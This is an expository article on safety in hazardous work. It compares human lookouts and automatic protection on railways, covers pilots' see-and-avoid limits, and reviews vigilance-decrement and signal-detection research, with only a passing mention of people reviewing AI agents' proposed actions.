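# Human vigilance and automatic protection as safeguards in hazardous systems

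## What is the difference between keeping watch and being protected?

Vigilance, as psychologists and safety engineers use the word, means keeping watch over time for a rare and unpredictable event. Many hazardous jobs depend on it. A lookout beside a railway watches for trains, a pilot scans the sky for other aircraft, and a driver reads signals. More recently, people have begun to approve or refuse the actions proposed by AI agents, which are AI systems that do things such as run commands rather than only answer. Elsewhere, engineers have removed the need for anyone to notice the danger, by using a fence to keep people away from it or equipment to stop it. The evidence on these two approaches addresses whether people can detect a hazard in time to escape it, what accident investigators have found where safety depended on somebody noticing, and whether a person who reviews an automated system's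 actions has the same weakness as a railway lookout.

Railways have used human vigilance and automatic protection side by side in track repair, and have written rules for each. When a gang packs stone under the sleepers of a main line where trains pass at 100 mph, everyone has to be off the rails before each train arrives. There are five broad ways to ensure this.

### Five ways to keep a track gang safe

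The workers can watch for trains themselves. American federal rules call this individual train detection and allow it only for a lone worker in narrowly defined circumstances (*Railroad Workplace Safety*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations). The worker must look up often enough to see each train, realise which track it is on and step clear, while part of their attention is on the repair.

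A gang therefore needs something more, traditionally a lookout, who watches for trains and warns the others. This system is called unassisted lookout working in Britain and train approach warning in the United States, where the rules do not allow the lookout any other duty. The warning must come early enough for everyone to be in a place of safety at least 15 seconds before the fastest permitted train could reach them (ten seconds in Britain), and even workers who are facing away or using noisy tools must notice it. Having someone watch for trains and do nothing else is a real improvement, but the workers' safety still depends on the lookout seeing every train in time and sounding the warning, and on each worker hearing it, stopping work and moving.

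Where a curve hides the trains, a distant lookout stands further up the line and waves a flag to warn the lookout at the site. *Near miss between a train and a track worker at Peterborough* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes how this arrangement failed. The distant lookout thought he had seen the signal that work was over, and left. Another team's lookout soon stood in the same spot, watching for trains from the opposite direction. The site lookout, standing on the fast line, saw a figure where he expected one and no flag waving. He had just dropped some keys and thought he had time to pick them up. A train was approaching at 102 mph. Its driver sounded the horn, and the man got clear about 2.5 seconds before it reached him.

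A device can take over part of the work of keeping watch. With the Lookout Operated Warning System (LOWS), a lookout still watches for trains but presses switches on a radio transmitter to set off lights and a siren beside the gang. Network Rail, which owns Britain's main lines, has used the version discussed below since 2008. With the Train Operated Warning System, the train triggers the alarm, so nobody has to watch for the train, but somebody must still act on the alarm. At Egmanton, on the East Coast Main Line, in 2017, the person in charge used the alarm as a cue for the lookout to start looking, because that gave the gang more time on the track. RAIB (2018) found that both men became distracted and forgot about the warning. The gang jumped clear with less than two seconds to spare.

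Equipment can also stop the train. In the United States, positive train control stops a train before it enters an established work zone without authority, according to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA)'s *Information Guide on Positive Train Control* (2022). Neither the driver nor the gang has to notice anything at that moment, but someone must already have set up the zone on the right track and in the right place, and the gang must stay inside it. FRA has seen a worker request a zone on the wrong main track. The system enforces the zone that the dispatcher put in place, even if the gang meant a different one. The equipment must also be working. If it fails on the way, the train may continue at limited speed to the next repair point, and until then it will not brake automatically for a work zone.

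Finally, the railway can close the line. For a short job the signaller holds signals at danger, which is a line blockage; for a long one, engineers take possession of the track. Under the American procedure called foul time, the dispatcher first withholds permission from every train. The worker in charge repeats back the track, the limits and the times, and no train may enter until that worker has reported clear. Nobody needs to watch for trains, since none should come, but everyone must be referring to the same piece of track. RAIB's *Summary of learning* (2020, updated May 2025) describes a case at Morton Junction in which the person in charge unknowingly used the paperwork for a different location and blocked a section about seven miles away. The group then walked on to an open line. Even a correct blockage depends on drivers obeying the red signals, unless automatic equipment will brake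 the train when they don't.

### Warning, protection and the hierarchy of controls

A warning alerts people to an approaching hazard and relies on them to get out of its way. A lookout's horn and a warning system's siren are both warnings. A warning system is equipment that detects a hazard but relies on a person to respond. LOWS is weaker than this definition suggests because it also relies on a person to detect the hazard. Automatic protection, such as positive train control, is equipment that stops the hazard without needing anyone to notice it. Engineered separation keeps people and the hazard apart from the start, for instance by closing the line or putting up a fence.

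Network Rail makes nearly the same division. At the time of the Peterborough incident, its planning standard ranked seven "safe systems of work" and labelled the top three "protection" and the other four "warning". Closing every line came first, then a fence between the gang and any open line, then a gap of at least two metres. Next came permanent warning equipment, LOWS, portable warning equipment and finally lookouts alone. "Protection" here means separation, and the list includes no equipment that brakes a train. The label overstates the protection given by the two-metre gap, which works only if people stay on their side of it. The standard calls for a warden to keep them there, except in a group of two, and RAIB's list of investigations includes four near misses under this arrangement.

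The ranking is a railway version of the hierarchy of controls, a general principle of workplace safety. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, sets out five levels:

1. Elimination: remove the hazard.
2. Substitution: replace it with something safer.
3. Engineering controls: keep it from reaching people.
4. Administrative controls: change how people work, through training, rest breaks and the like.
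5. Personal protective equipment: give people hard hats, gloves and so on.

NIOSH ranks elimination, substitution and engineering controls above administrative controls and personal protective equipment because the first three work "without significant human interaction", while the other two take continual effort from workers and supervisors. On a railway track, elimination means having nobody there, and a fence is an engineering control. A lookout, however conscientious, is an administrative control. A hard hat is personal protective equipment and offers little protection against a train. Closing the line is harder to classify. It removes the hazard for as long as it lasts, but it depends on a conversation and a form, and NIOSH counts limiting access to hazardous areas as an administrative control.

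The hierarchy is not based on measured risks. RAIB's *Near miss involving track workers near Hest Bank, Lancashire* (2015) examined a failure of LOWS, which Network Rail ranked above lookouts with flags. The investigators said that they had not gathered the data to compare the two. They noted that with flags, the lookout at the site may see a train that the distant lookout missed, whereas the LOWS procedures did not provide a second lookout. They recommended that Network Rail reassess the ranking.

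Planners also easily set the hierarchy aside for convenience. Network Rail's 2010 edition let them skip line closure if arranging it would take disproportionate time. The person in charge at Hest Bank had found that the short blockages available made this sort of work hard to finish. At Peterborough, the manager reissued a stored plan for a routine inspection that used lookouts, the official last resort. His section was doing about 70% of its work under warning arrangements. Network Rail's Scotland route did not allow lookout-only working on open lines.

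Separating workers from trains can also fail. Of the 67 track-worker accidents and incidents that RAIB has investigated since 2005, lookout warning was the intended method in 25, and in another 31 the plan was not to work on an open line. These counts don't show that closed lines are more dangerous, because they depend on how much work people do each way and on which events RAIB investigates. Network Rail's data suggest that over 99% of the work was on closed lines by the end of 2023. Several of the failures around closed lines were mistakes about place or time, such as when a group put its equipment on the wrong pair of tracks or a worker returned to the track after handing the line back to the signaller.

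### Four outcomes, and designing for the safe failure

Any watch has four possible outcomes. When a train is coming, a lookout's warning is a hit and silence is a miss. When no train is coming, a warning is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. All four matter, because a lookout who sounded the horn all day would never miss a train, but the warnings would be useless. Psychologists therefore distinguish an observer's sensitivity (how well they can tell hazard from no hazard) from their criterion (how much evidence they need before reporting a hazard).

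A false alarm interrupts the gang's work for a few minutes, but a miss may kill someone. People on the track cannot tell a miss from a correct rejection until the train appears, because neither produces a warning. The man at Peterborough saw no flag and took that to mean no train was coming. The same problem arises at level crossings. In American regulations, the eCFR defines an "activation failure" as a failure of the warning equipment to announce a train at least 20 seconds before it arrives, which leads motorists to take the crossing to be safe.

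A fail-safe design makes a breakdown produce the safe state instead of silence. In LOWS, the siren goes off if the radio link to the lookout's transmitter drops for more than four seconds. If the transmitter tilts over, as it would if the lookout collapsed, it sounds an alarm, and the siren follows unless someone rights it within a few seconds. The version used at Hest Bank also had a vigilance switch, which the lookout had to press about every 20 seconds to show that he was still there. Each feature causes a false alarm where there would otherwise have been a missed warning.

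But false alarms wear out people's patience. Teams around Peterborough found that LOWS kept losing its signal and sounding the fail-safe warning, and by 2018 they had not used it there for about five years. They used flags instead, which have no fail-safe.

The equipment could detect whether a lookout was upright and responsive, but not whether he had warned the gang of a train. At Hest Bank in September 2014, the lookout had warned a gang of nine about all six southbound trains that had passed while the system was on. He gave no warning of the next, which came round the bend at 98 mph, and the last worker got clear about a second before it passed. RAIB found the equipment in working order. The lookout had seen the train and believed that he had given the warning. He may have pressed the vigilance switch by mistake, since it looked just like the warning switches and he had pressed it more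 than 380 times that shift. Or he may have forgotten while deliberately waiting, as he usually did because he could see trains long before the gang needed to move. The gang had no other protection if he made a mistake.

### What a clean record is worth

Until November 2018, no train had struck and killed a track worker on the British railway for nearly five years. Five workers then died in four accidents by February 2021. There were warning signs during the years without deaths. In RAIB's *Track workers class investigation* (2017), the chief inspector, Simon French, said that during 2015 alone his branch had identified 71 incidents in which people working outside possessions were at risk of being struck. Counting only deaths misses most safeguard failures, because a death also requires a train to arrive while somebody is still on the rails, with no shout or horn in the last few seconds.

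A safeguard also gets a proper test only when the hazard arrives and nothing else would stop it. If every driver braked in time, positive train control could guard a work zone for years without an accident, but that record would be evidence about the drivers, not the system. Even with proper tests, it takes many to show that a safeguard is reliable. One that fails one time in a hundred, a rate engineers call the probability of failure on demand, has about a 60% chance of getting through its first fifty tests without a failure and a 37% chance of getting through a hundred. It takes roughly 300 tests in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a hundred.

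Lookouts do have an advantage here, because on busy lines they must spot trains several times an hour, and their lapses could show up as near misses well before anyone dies. That helps only if someone reports the lapses or goes to see how the work is done. RAIB's *Summary of learning* (2024), on how managers check that staff follow the rules, warns that a weakness may stay hidden until better checking or an accident reveals it. After a train killed two workers at Margam in 2019, RAIB concluded that the unsafe practices behind the accident had probably been in use for some time. Local managers had been checking the paperwork after each job and had little time to visit the track.

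## Can a lookout see the hazard early enough?

Even an alert lookout's warning helps only if the hazard comes into view soon enough for people to get out of its way. Whether it does depends on speed, distance and eyesight, so it can be calculated in advance without knowing how attentive the lookout will be. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in aviation, where pilots in clear weather rely on see-and-avoid, the rule that they prevent collisions by looking for other aircraft and steering clear of them.

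### The 12.5 seconds after a pilot sees another aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, publishes a time budget for avoiding a collision. The table in the FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022) has six steps:

| Step | Seconds | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| See the object | 0.1 | 1% |
| Recognise it as an aircraft | 1.0 | 8% |
| Realise that it is on a collision course | 5.0 | 40% |
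| Decide which way to turn | 4.0 | 32% |
| Move the controls | 0.4 | 3% |
| Wait for the aircraft to respond | 2.0 | 16% |
| Total | 12.5 | 100% |

Nearly three-quarters of the time goes on judging whether the other aircraft is a threat and deciding what to do about it, and faster reflexes would save almost no time.

The time budget is probably too short for most pilots, because its figures come from US naval aviation, where pilots are highly trained and aircraft turn quickly. In *Illustrative probabilities of visual acquisition with TCAS I*, a study for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, Hutchinson (2009) used 15 seconds for small jets instead. He noted that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, had treated 15 seconds as the absolute minimum.

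The time budget also starts only when the pilot sees the other aircraft, so it excludes the time spent searching for it and the one or two seconds the eyes take to refocus from the instrument panel to the distance.

### How large an approaching aircraft looks

An object's apparent size, as an angle in radians, is roughly its width divided by its distance. For two aircraft on a collision course, the distance is the closing speed multiplied by the time left. So:

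apparent size ≈ width ÷ (closing speed × time left)

An approaching aircraft's apparent size doubles whenever the time left before collision halves. A light aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan might approach head-on at a closing speed of 240 knots (123 metres per second) if both aircraft are flying at 120 knots. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full moon is about 30 arcminutes wide.

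| Time to collision | Distance | Apparent wingspan |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 7.4 km | 5 arcminutes |
| 30 seconds | 3.7 km | 10 arcminutes |
| 12.5 seconds | 1.5 km | 24.5 arcminutes |
| 5 seconds | 620 m | 61 arcminutes (1 degree) |
| 1 second | 120 m | 306 arcminutes (5 degrees) |

Thirty seconds before a collision, the other aircraft looks a third as wide as the moon. It still looks narrower than the moon when the 12.5 seconds begin, and most of its growth comes too late for the pilot to react.

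Estimates differ on how large another aircraft must look before a pilot can identify it. In *Limitations of the See-and-Avoid Principle*, Hobbs (1991) reviewed the research for Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation after two light aircraft collided in good visibility in 1988, killing four people. He reported that the NTSB had suggested 12 arcminutes after a collision near Salt Lake City, while others thought 24 to 36 arcminutes was realistic in less than ideal conditions.

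The aircraft in the example reaches 12 arcminutes about 25 seconds before the collision, which leaves the pilot 13 seconds to find it. It reaches 24 arcminutes with 12.8 seconds left, so the pilot would have to be looking straight at it at that moment. When it reaches 36 arcminutes, 8.5 seconds remain and the pilot is four seconds too late.

A pilot could have less time than these calculations suggest, because a wing is thin and hard to see from the front. If only a fuselage 1.2 metres wide stands out, it reaches 12 arcminutes less than three seconds before impact. A pilot could also have more time, because the eye can make out a dot long before it can identify an aeroplane. Hutchinson calculated that a Piper PA-23, a small twin-engined aircraft with an 11.3-metre wingspan, is just resolvable head-on at about five nautical miles (9 km), which is 75 seconds away at 240 knots. Hobbs himself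 thought that no single threshold could be right, since vision five degrees from the centre of gaze is only a quarter as sharp. In principle, a pilot may have a minute to see the dot, but finding it is difficult.

### A dot that does not move

Suppose two aircraft are flying straight towards the point where their paths cross. One is 4 km from that point and the other, flying at half the speed, is 2 km from it, so they will arrive together. Halfway there, they are 2 km and 1 km from the point. The triangle formed by the two aircraft and the crossing point is now half the size, but its angles are the same, so each pilot sees the other in the same direction as before.

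An aircraft on a collision course stays in one place on the windscreen and slowly grows. Human vision detects movement well but often misses things that keep still, so an aircraft that catches a pilot's eye by drifting across the view will usually miss. The time budget allows five seconds for recognising a collision course, perhaps because the pilot has to watch the other aircraft long enough to be sure it is not moving across the windscreen.

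The FAA calls the sudden growth in an aircraft's apparent size just before a collision the "blossom effect", and warns that a smeared bug on the windscreen can hide an aircraft until it is too late. A window post can also keep an aircraft hidden unless the pilot moves their head. Pilots cannot see an aircraft catching up from behind, and Hutchinson assumed that nothing more than 105 degrees from straight ahead was visible.

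Searching the rest of the sky takes time because eyes move in jumps, and people see only in the pauses between them. American guidance recommended moving the gaze by no more than ten degrees at a time and pausing for about a second. Hobbs worked out that scanning a strip of sky 180 degrees wide and 30 degrees high would take 54 pauses, or 54 seconds. To finish that scan with 12.5 seconds left, the pilot in the example would have to start when the other aircraft was 8 km away and less than five arcminutes wide. The traffic would also have moved by the end of the scan. Pilots have other tasks too, and in a 1976 American study that Hobbs cites, private pilots spent only about half their time looking outside.

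Making aircraft brighter does little to help others see them by day. Hobbs reported that a flashing strobe would need an intensity of more than 100,000 candelas to be visible at three nautical miles in full daylight, and most aircraft strobes produced between 100 and 400. Fluorescent paint can make aircraft harder to see. In 1961 trials, the aircraft was darker than its background in 80% of first sightings, so a brighter one would have blended in.

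### Flying an aircraft past people who are not expecting it

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested how often pilots see an aircraft that nobody has told them about. *Unalerted Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition* (Andrews, 1991) describes flights in 1986 by 24 general aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines and the military. The pilots believed they were in a study of cockpit workload. Each flew a single-engined Beech Bonanza around a triangular route for about 45 minutes, answering questions about navigation and calling out any traffic they saw.

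The researchers had not told the 24 pilots that a twin-engined Cessna would fly past each of them three times, 500 feet above or below and as close as possible horizontally. Ground radar tracked both aircraft, and a safety pilot noted when the pilot being tested saw the Cessna. Only two pilots worked out that the Cessna was part of the test, both after the third pass.

Andrews obtained data from 64 passes. The pilots saw the Cessna in 36 of them (56%), at a median distance of 0.99 nautical miles. Some of these sightings were too late to be useful. Dividing each sighting distance by the average closing speed suggests that pilots had at least 12.5 seconds in only about a third of the 64 passes. These pilots were cruising, with a fairly low workload, beside an observer who they knew would report on the flight. Andrews thought being observed might have made them more careful than usual, though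 some were coping with an unfamiliar aircraft.

He then fitted a model to the results. In any second, the pilot's chance of spotting the other aircraft is

chance per second = β × A ÷ r²

Here A is the aircraft's visible area, r is its distance from the pilot, and β (beta) measures how effectively the pilot searches. A ÷ r² is the portion of the view that the aircraft fills. The best fit for β was 17,000. If A is 70 square feet, roughly the area of a small aircraft seen from the front, the pilot has a 3.2% chance of spotting it in each second at one nautical mile and a 0.8% chance at two.

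These chances add up as the aircraft approaches. In perfectly clear air, the chance of having seen it by the time t seconds remain is

P = 1 − exp(−βA ÷ (v²t))

where v is the closing speed. Andrews's predictions, with a small allowance for haze, were:

| Closing speed | Seen by 30 seconds before collision | By 18 seconds | By 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 knots | 44% | 69% | 85% |
| 240 knots | 9% | 20% | 33% |
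| 360 knots | 3% | 7% | 14% |

At a closing speed of 240 knots, searching twice as effectively would raise a pilot's chance of seeing the other aircraft at least 12 seconds before collision from 33% to about 55%. Halving the closing speed would raise it to 85%. Speed has the larger effect because it is squared in the formula. A faster aircraft is further away at any given time before collision, and it spends less time at each distance.

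Very clear weather may not help either. On one unusually clear day, the researchers had to abandon all three passes because the Cessna's crew had not found the Bonanza by the time the aircraft were two nautical miles apart, even though they knew it was there and had radar to help. Andrews suspected that haze near the horizon normally provides a bright background that makes aircraft easier to see.

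### What an alert adds

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots of nearby aircraft and can tell them to climb or descend. *Modeling of Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition* (Andrews, 1989) describes tests in which six pilots had a prototype. A display showed them roughly where the other aircraft was, and they sighted it in 57 of 66 encounters (86%), at a median distance of 1.4 nautical miles. In five of the other nine encounters, TCAS had told the pilot to climb, and the raised nose hid the traffic passing below.

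The value of β that fitted these results was 140,000, about eight times higher, so one second of searching with an alert was worth about eight seconds without one. The alerted pilots knew that another aircraft would intercept them from time to time and the others did not, so some of the gain may have come from expecting traffic. Still, an eightfold difference is large, and it has a simple explanation. The equipment had already located the aircraft, so the pilot no longer had to search the whole sky.

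Hutchinson used Andrews's values to calculate how much an alert would improve a pilot's chance of seeing another aircraft in time. For a head-on approach by the Piper PA-23 at 350 knots in perfect visibility, a pilot without an alert had a 14% chance of seeing it at least 15 seconds before the collision. An alert 31 seconds before the collision raised the chance to 60%, which still left a 40% chance of not seeing the aircraft in time.

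At higher speeds, even an alert helps little. Hutchinson considered a jet flying at 300 knots towards a Mirage fighter flying at 600. From the front, the Mirage is too small for the eye to resolve beyond about 4.2 nautical miles, and the two aircraft cover that distance in 17 seconds. If the pilot needs 15 seconds to avoid a collision, that leaves two seconds to spot the Mirage, however early the alert came.

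### Newer trials and an argument about the conclusion

More recent trials have not produced better results. In tests by ASSURE, a group of universities that studies drones for the FAA, 59 pilots tried to spot another aircraft and call it out (*Validation of Low-Altitude Detect and Avoid Standards*, 2023). They saw it in 143 of 298 encounters with fixed-wing aircraft (48%). The researchers estimated β at about 7,400, less than half of Andrews's figure, but the two values are not directly comparable because the researchers modelled the view from the cockpit differently.

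A follow-up study, ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), drew on 137 pilots and used eye-tracking glasses. Less experienced pilots often searched only a narrow range of angles outside the cockpit, while more experienced pilots looked more widely, so training could help with part of the problem. The FAA paid for both studies but had not reviewed either report when it was published.

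Hobbs had already concluded in 1991 that, without alerts, see-and-avoid was a last resort at low closing speeds and "completely unsuitable as a primary traffic separation method for scheduled services". He accepted that it prevents many collisions, and cited a 1970 estimate that it averts 97% of possible collisions at closing speeds of 101 to 199 knots but only 47% above 400 knots. But he thought light traffic and chance were a large part of the reason there were so few collisions.

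Australia's aviation regulator accepted that airspace planners should take these limits into account, but in 2001 it refused to promise that scheduled flights would never rely on unalerted see-and-avoid alone. That would have required air traffic control wherever they flew, at a cost it considered out of proportion to the risk. It also worried that pilots who expected radio alerts might look out less. These arguments concern how likely two aircraft are to meet and how to spend money on safety, not a pilot's chance of seeing the other aircraft once the two are on a collision course.

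### The same sum beside a railway

A lookout has a great advantage over a pilot, because a train can only come along the rails. There is no need to search the sky. The time budget still applies:

sighting distance = train speed × (time to warn + time to get clear + safety margin)

The required sighting distance depends on the margin, which is 15 seconds under American rules and ten in Britain, and on the highest speed permitted on the line. A slower train doesn't shorten the distance, because the next one may be faster.

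On a line where trains may run at 110 mph (49 metres per second), a lookout might need two seconds to recognise a train and sound the warning, and the gang might need eight to stop work, put down their tools and step clear. With the American margin, the total is 25 seconds, so the lookout must be able to see about 1,230 metres, or three-quarters of a mile. With the British margin, it is 20 seconds and about 980 metres. If the gang needs five more seconds to move heavy equipment, the lookout must be able to see another 246 metres.

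At 1,230 metres, the front of a train 2.8 metres wide is about 8 arcminutes across, which is smaller than the approaching aircraft appeared at 30 seconds. The train's headlights help, as does knowing where to look. But like the aircraft, the train barely moves across the lookout's view, because it is coming almost straight at them.

The sum allows no time for the lookout to look the other way. If the view is exactly 1,230 metres and a train appears just as the lookout turns to check the opposite direction for four seconds, the 15-second margin falls to 11. Under the British rule, with a view of exactly 980 metres, the same four seconds would cut the margin from 10 seconds to 6. The margin therefore has to cover ordinary human behaviour as well as mishaps such as a worker tripping.

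The distance can also change during a shift. The NTSB safety alert *Watchman/Lookout* (2017) advises that when conditions interfere with a lookout's ability to see trains or warn of them, the lookout must clear everyone from the track at once. Planners can also get the distance wrong from the start. At Edgemont, South Dakota, where a train killed two workers in 2017, investigators found that the view was about half as long as the rule required.

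On a 110 mph line, the American margin of 15 seconds alone takes up 738 metres. If a curve hides trains until they are 600 metres away, the gang has about 12 seconds after one comes into view. Even a lookout who saw the train and warned them instantly could not get them clear with 15 seconds to spare. The railway would have to slow the trains, detect them beyond the curve with a second lookout or a device on the track, or close the line.

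## How reliably do people notice rare events during a long watch?

A lookout with a clear view of 1,230 metres still has to notice the train when it appears. Psychologists began to study this problem during the Second World War, because British aircrew kept missing submarines. On long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, radar operators watched their screens for the small blips that marked German U-boats. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 chapter from the US National Research Council, reports that they missed more blips the longer they watched, although they were trained and had every reason to do the job well. Their shifts lasted eight hours, according to a short history of the subject by Noyes.

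### Mackworth's clock

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He replaced the radar screen with a six-inch pointer that moved round a blank white circle, one step a second. Now and then the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the person watching had to report it. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives 12 in half an hour, or one step in 150. The second rate is closer to the figure of just over half a percent from PsyToolkit, a software package for psychology experiments.

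When people watched for two hours without stopping, their detection rate fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then more slowly until the end of the session. Others watched for half an hour, rested for half an hour and watched again, and the break restored their performance completely.

Mackworth had another group wait for a telephone message while watching the clock. They did worse overall, but improved sharply after the call, which came an hour into the watch and encouraged them to try harder. A further group had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and Mackworth told them to expect more double jumps at that point. The warning made no difference. The phone call both interrupted the watch and encouraged the watcher, so it is unclear which helped. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate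 (2025) favour the interruption. They report that a break, a phone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in Mackworth's experiments, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Psychologists call the decline in detection during a long watch the vigilance decrement, and many experiments have reproduced it. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the loss comes in the first 15. When the task is very demanding, it can start within a few minutes. If lookouts' attention declines at the same pace, hourly relief comes too late to prevent most of the loss. But Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, point out that this smooth decline describes a group average and often fits individuals badly. Some people show no decline at all.

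### One observer, two rates of danger

Mackworth counted misses, but misses alone cannot show whether observers had poor sensitivity or a strict criterion for reporting a signal. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue in *Beyond detection rate* that many modern studies still have this problem. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from criterion by also counting false alarms.

Suppose that each look along the track gives a lookout some amount of evidence that a train is coming. The amount varies even when nothing has changed, because a shadow can resemble a train and haze can hide one. The looks with no train form a bell curve on the scale of evidence, and the looks with a train form another curve further up the scale. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the point on the scale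 above which the lookout reports a train. Then:

share of targets missed = Φ(c − d′)

share of non-targets reported by mistake = 1 − Φ(c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Raising the criterion reduces false alarms but increases misses, and only a larger d′ reduces both. At a symposium in 1961, a participant suggested that observers who detected more signals and raised fewer false alarms after practice had become stricter. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent disagreed because stricter observers would have detected fewer signals too; practice had instead moved the two curves apart.

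Now take an observer whose d′ is always 3. This observer first sees a target once in 10 trials and then once in 1,000. The criterion that gives the fewest mistakes is

c = d′ ÷ 2 + ln(non-targets per target) ÷ d′

which comes to 2.23 when there are nine non-targets for each target, and 3.80 when there are 999.

| How often a target appears | Criterion | Targets missed | False alarms in 100,000 trials | Alarms that are true |
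|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.23 | 22% | 1,153 | 87% |
| 1 in 1,000, same criterion | 2.23 | 22% | 1,280 | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000, stricter criterion | 3.80 | 79% | 7 | 75% |

The observer is equally good at telling targets from non-targets in all three rows. If the criterion stays the same when targets become rare, the observer still misses 22% of them, but 94% of alarms are false. If the observer adjusts the criterion to make as few mistakes as possible, the miss rate rises to 79%. By the usual measure of accuracy, that is an improvement, because total mistakes in 100,000 trials fall from 1,302 to 86. Someone who never reported anything would make only 100 mistakes but would miss every target.

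A lookout's misses do far more harm than false alarms, so a lookout should not aim simply to make the fewest mistakes. If each miss counted as much as 111 false alarms, the best criterion for the rare targets would again be 2.23. But a lookout who keeps to that criterion has to deal with false alarms every day, and may go years without failing to notice a train.

### Missing what is rarely there

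People become stricter about what they report when targets are rare. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report any row with one slightly larger disc. These targets made up between 2% and 36% of the rows. When targets were rarer, people detected a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms, as the theory predicts for a stricter criterion.

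People miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. The best-known experiments on it are by the American psychologist Jeremy Wolfe. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools among overlapping pictures of objects, a crude imitation of an X-rayed suitcase. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When one in ten did, they missed 16%, and when one in a hundred did, they missed 30%. Some of these misses happened because people stopped searching sooner when tools were rare.

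*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), by Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff, offered a less worrying explanation of why people miss rare targets. After pressing "no" hundreds of times, people may press it again before they can stop themselves, even though they have seen the target. When people could correct their previous answer, the effect of rarity almost vanished. Wolfe's group then repeated the test with more realistic pictures of baggage, and people still failed to report many of the rare targets.

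Wolfe and colleagues also tried to lower the miss rate. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), they reported that several attempts to make people less strict about saying a target was present had failed. Short bursts of practice helped when targets were common and people learned after each answer whether it was right. People then kept their more lenient criterion for a while after targets became rare again.

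Professionals show the same pattern. Wolfe and three colleagues tested 125 newly trained American airport screeners in 2013, as part of the screeners' final assessment. The screeners found a larger share of the threats in simulated bags when half the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did. They also did better on rare threats after a block of bags in which threats were common.

A study of breast cancer screening by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe, also from 2013, came closer to ordinary work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it to a hospital's normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The images were the same, so harder cases cannot explain the difference. Some of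 it may have come from the setting, since deciding to recall a patient in a test session has no consequences.

The prevalence effect may help explain why detection falls during a long watch, though it also occurs without one. People often begin an experiment expecting more targets than it contains. As the watch goes on, they learn how rare the targets are and report fewer. According to Klein and Feltmate, an analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this shift in expectations as a major cause of the decrement. Expectations also persist after conditions change. People who train with frequent signals detect more in a later test, whether its signals are frequent or rare.

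Rare events can become easier to miss as a watch goes on, even when frequent ones do not. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* reports an experiment with 110-second blocks, each containing either 16 targets or two. In the first block, people missed 29% of the frequent targets and 40% of the rare ones. The miss rate for frequent targets then fell to about 17%, while the rate for rare targets rose to 76% in the last block. The rates for rare targets are imprecise because there were only two per block, but there was good evidence of a difference between the two conditions from the fourth block onwards.

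### What changes in the watcher?

Psychologists have disagreed for sixty years about whether time on watch affects people's sensitivity, their criterion for reporting a signal, or whether they are watching at all. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people became stricter about reporting signals as the watch went on, though the number of correct detections in their experiment did not fall. The same year, J. Mackworth and Taylor found that people became less able to detect brief pauses in a smoothly moving clock hand.

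In 1979, Parasuraman showed that how reliably people notice rare events during a watch could depend on the task. He played people a sound either 15 or 30 times a minute, in three blocks of 15 minutes. Some people listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. Others listened for a tone that was slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Correct detections and false alarms fell in every group, which suggests that everyone became stricter about reporting a tone. Sensitivity fell only in the group that had to remember the usual loudness and heard 30 sounds a minute.

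See and colleagues soon contradicted this conclusion. In 1995, they combined 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions, and sensitivity had fallen in the large majority of them, including many slower tasks and tasks that did not rely on memory.

Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this loss could be an illusion, because people in these experiments raise so few false alarms. Suppose the observer with a d′ of 3 becomes stricter halfway through a watch and moves the criterion from 2.23 to 3. Detections fall from 78% to 50%. With 100 non-targets in each half, the observer will raise about one false alarm in the first half and probably none in the second. The formula for d′ does not work with a false-alarm rate of zero, so researchers often enter half a false alarm instead. The calculated d′ then falls from 3.1 to 2.6, even though the observer's real sensitivity has not changed.

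To test the idea, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a series of words for four-legged animals. For one group, they added a few lures, words for other kinds of creature, which produced enough false alarms to measure. Comparing responses to targets and lures showed that people had become stricter about responding but no less sensitive. Fraulini and colleagues criticised the argument on theoretical and methodological grounds. Klein and Feltmate agree with Fraulini and colleagues that Thomson's paper ignores large parts of the literature, and they think it would be wrong to dismiss loss of sensitivity altogether.

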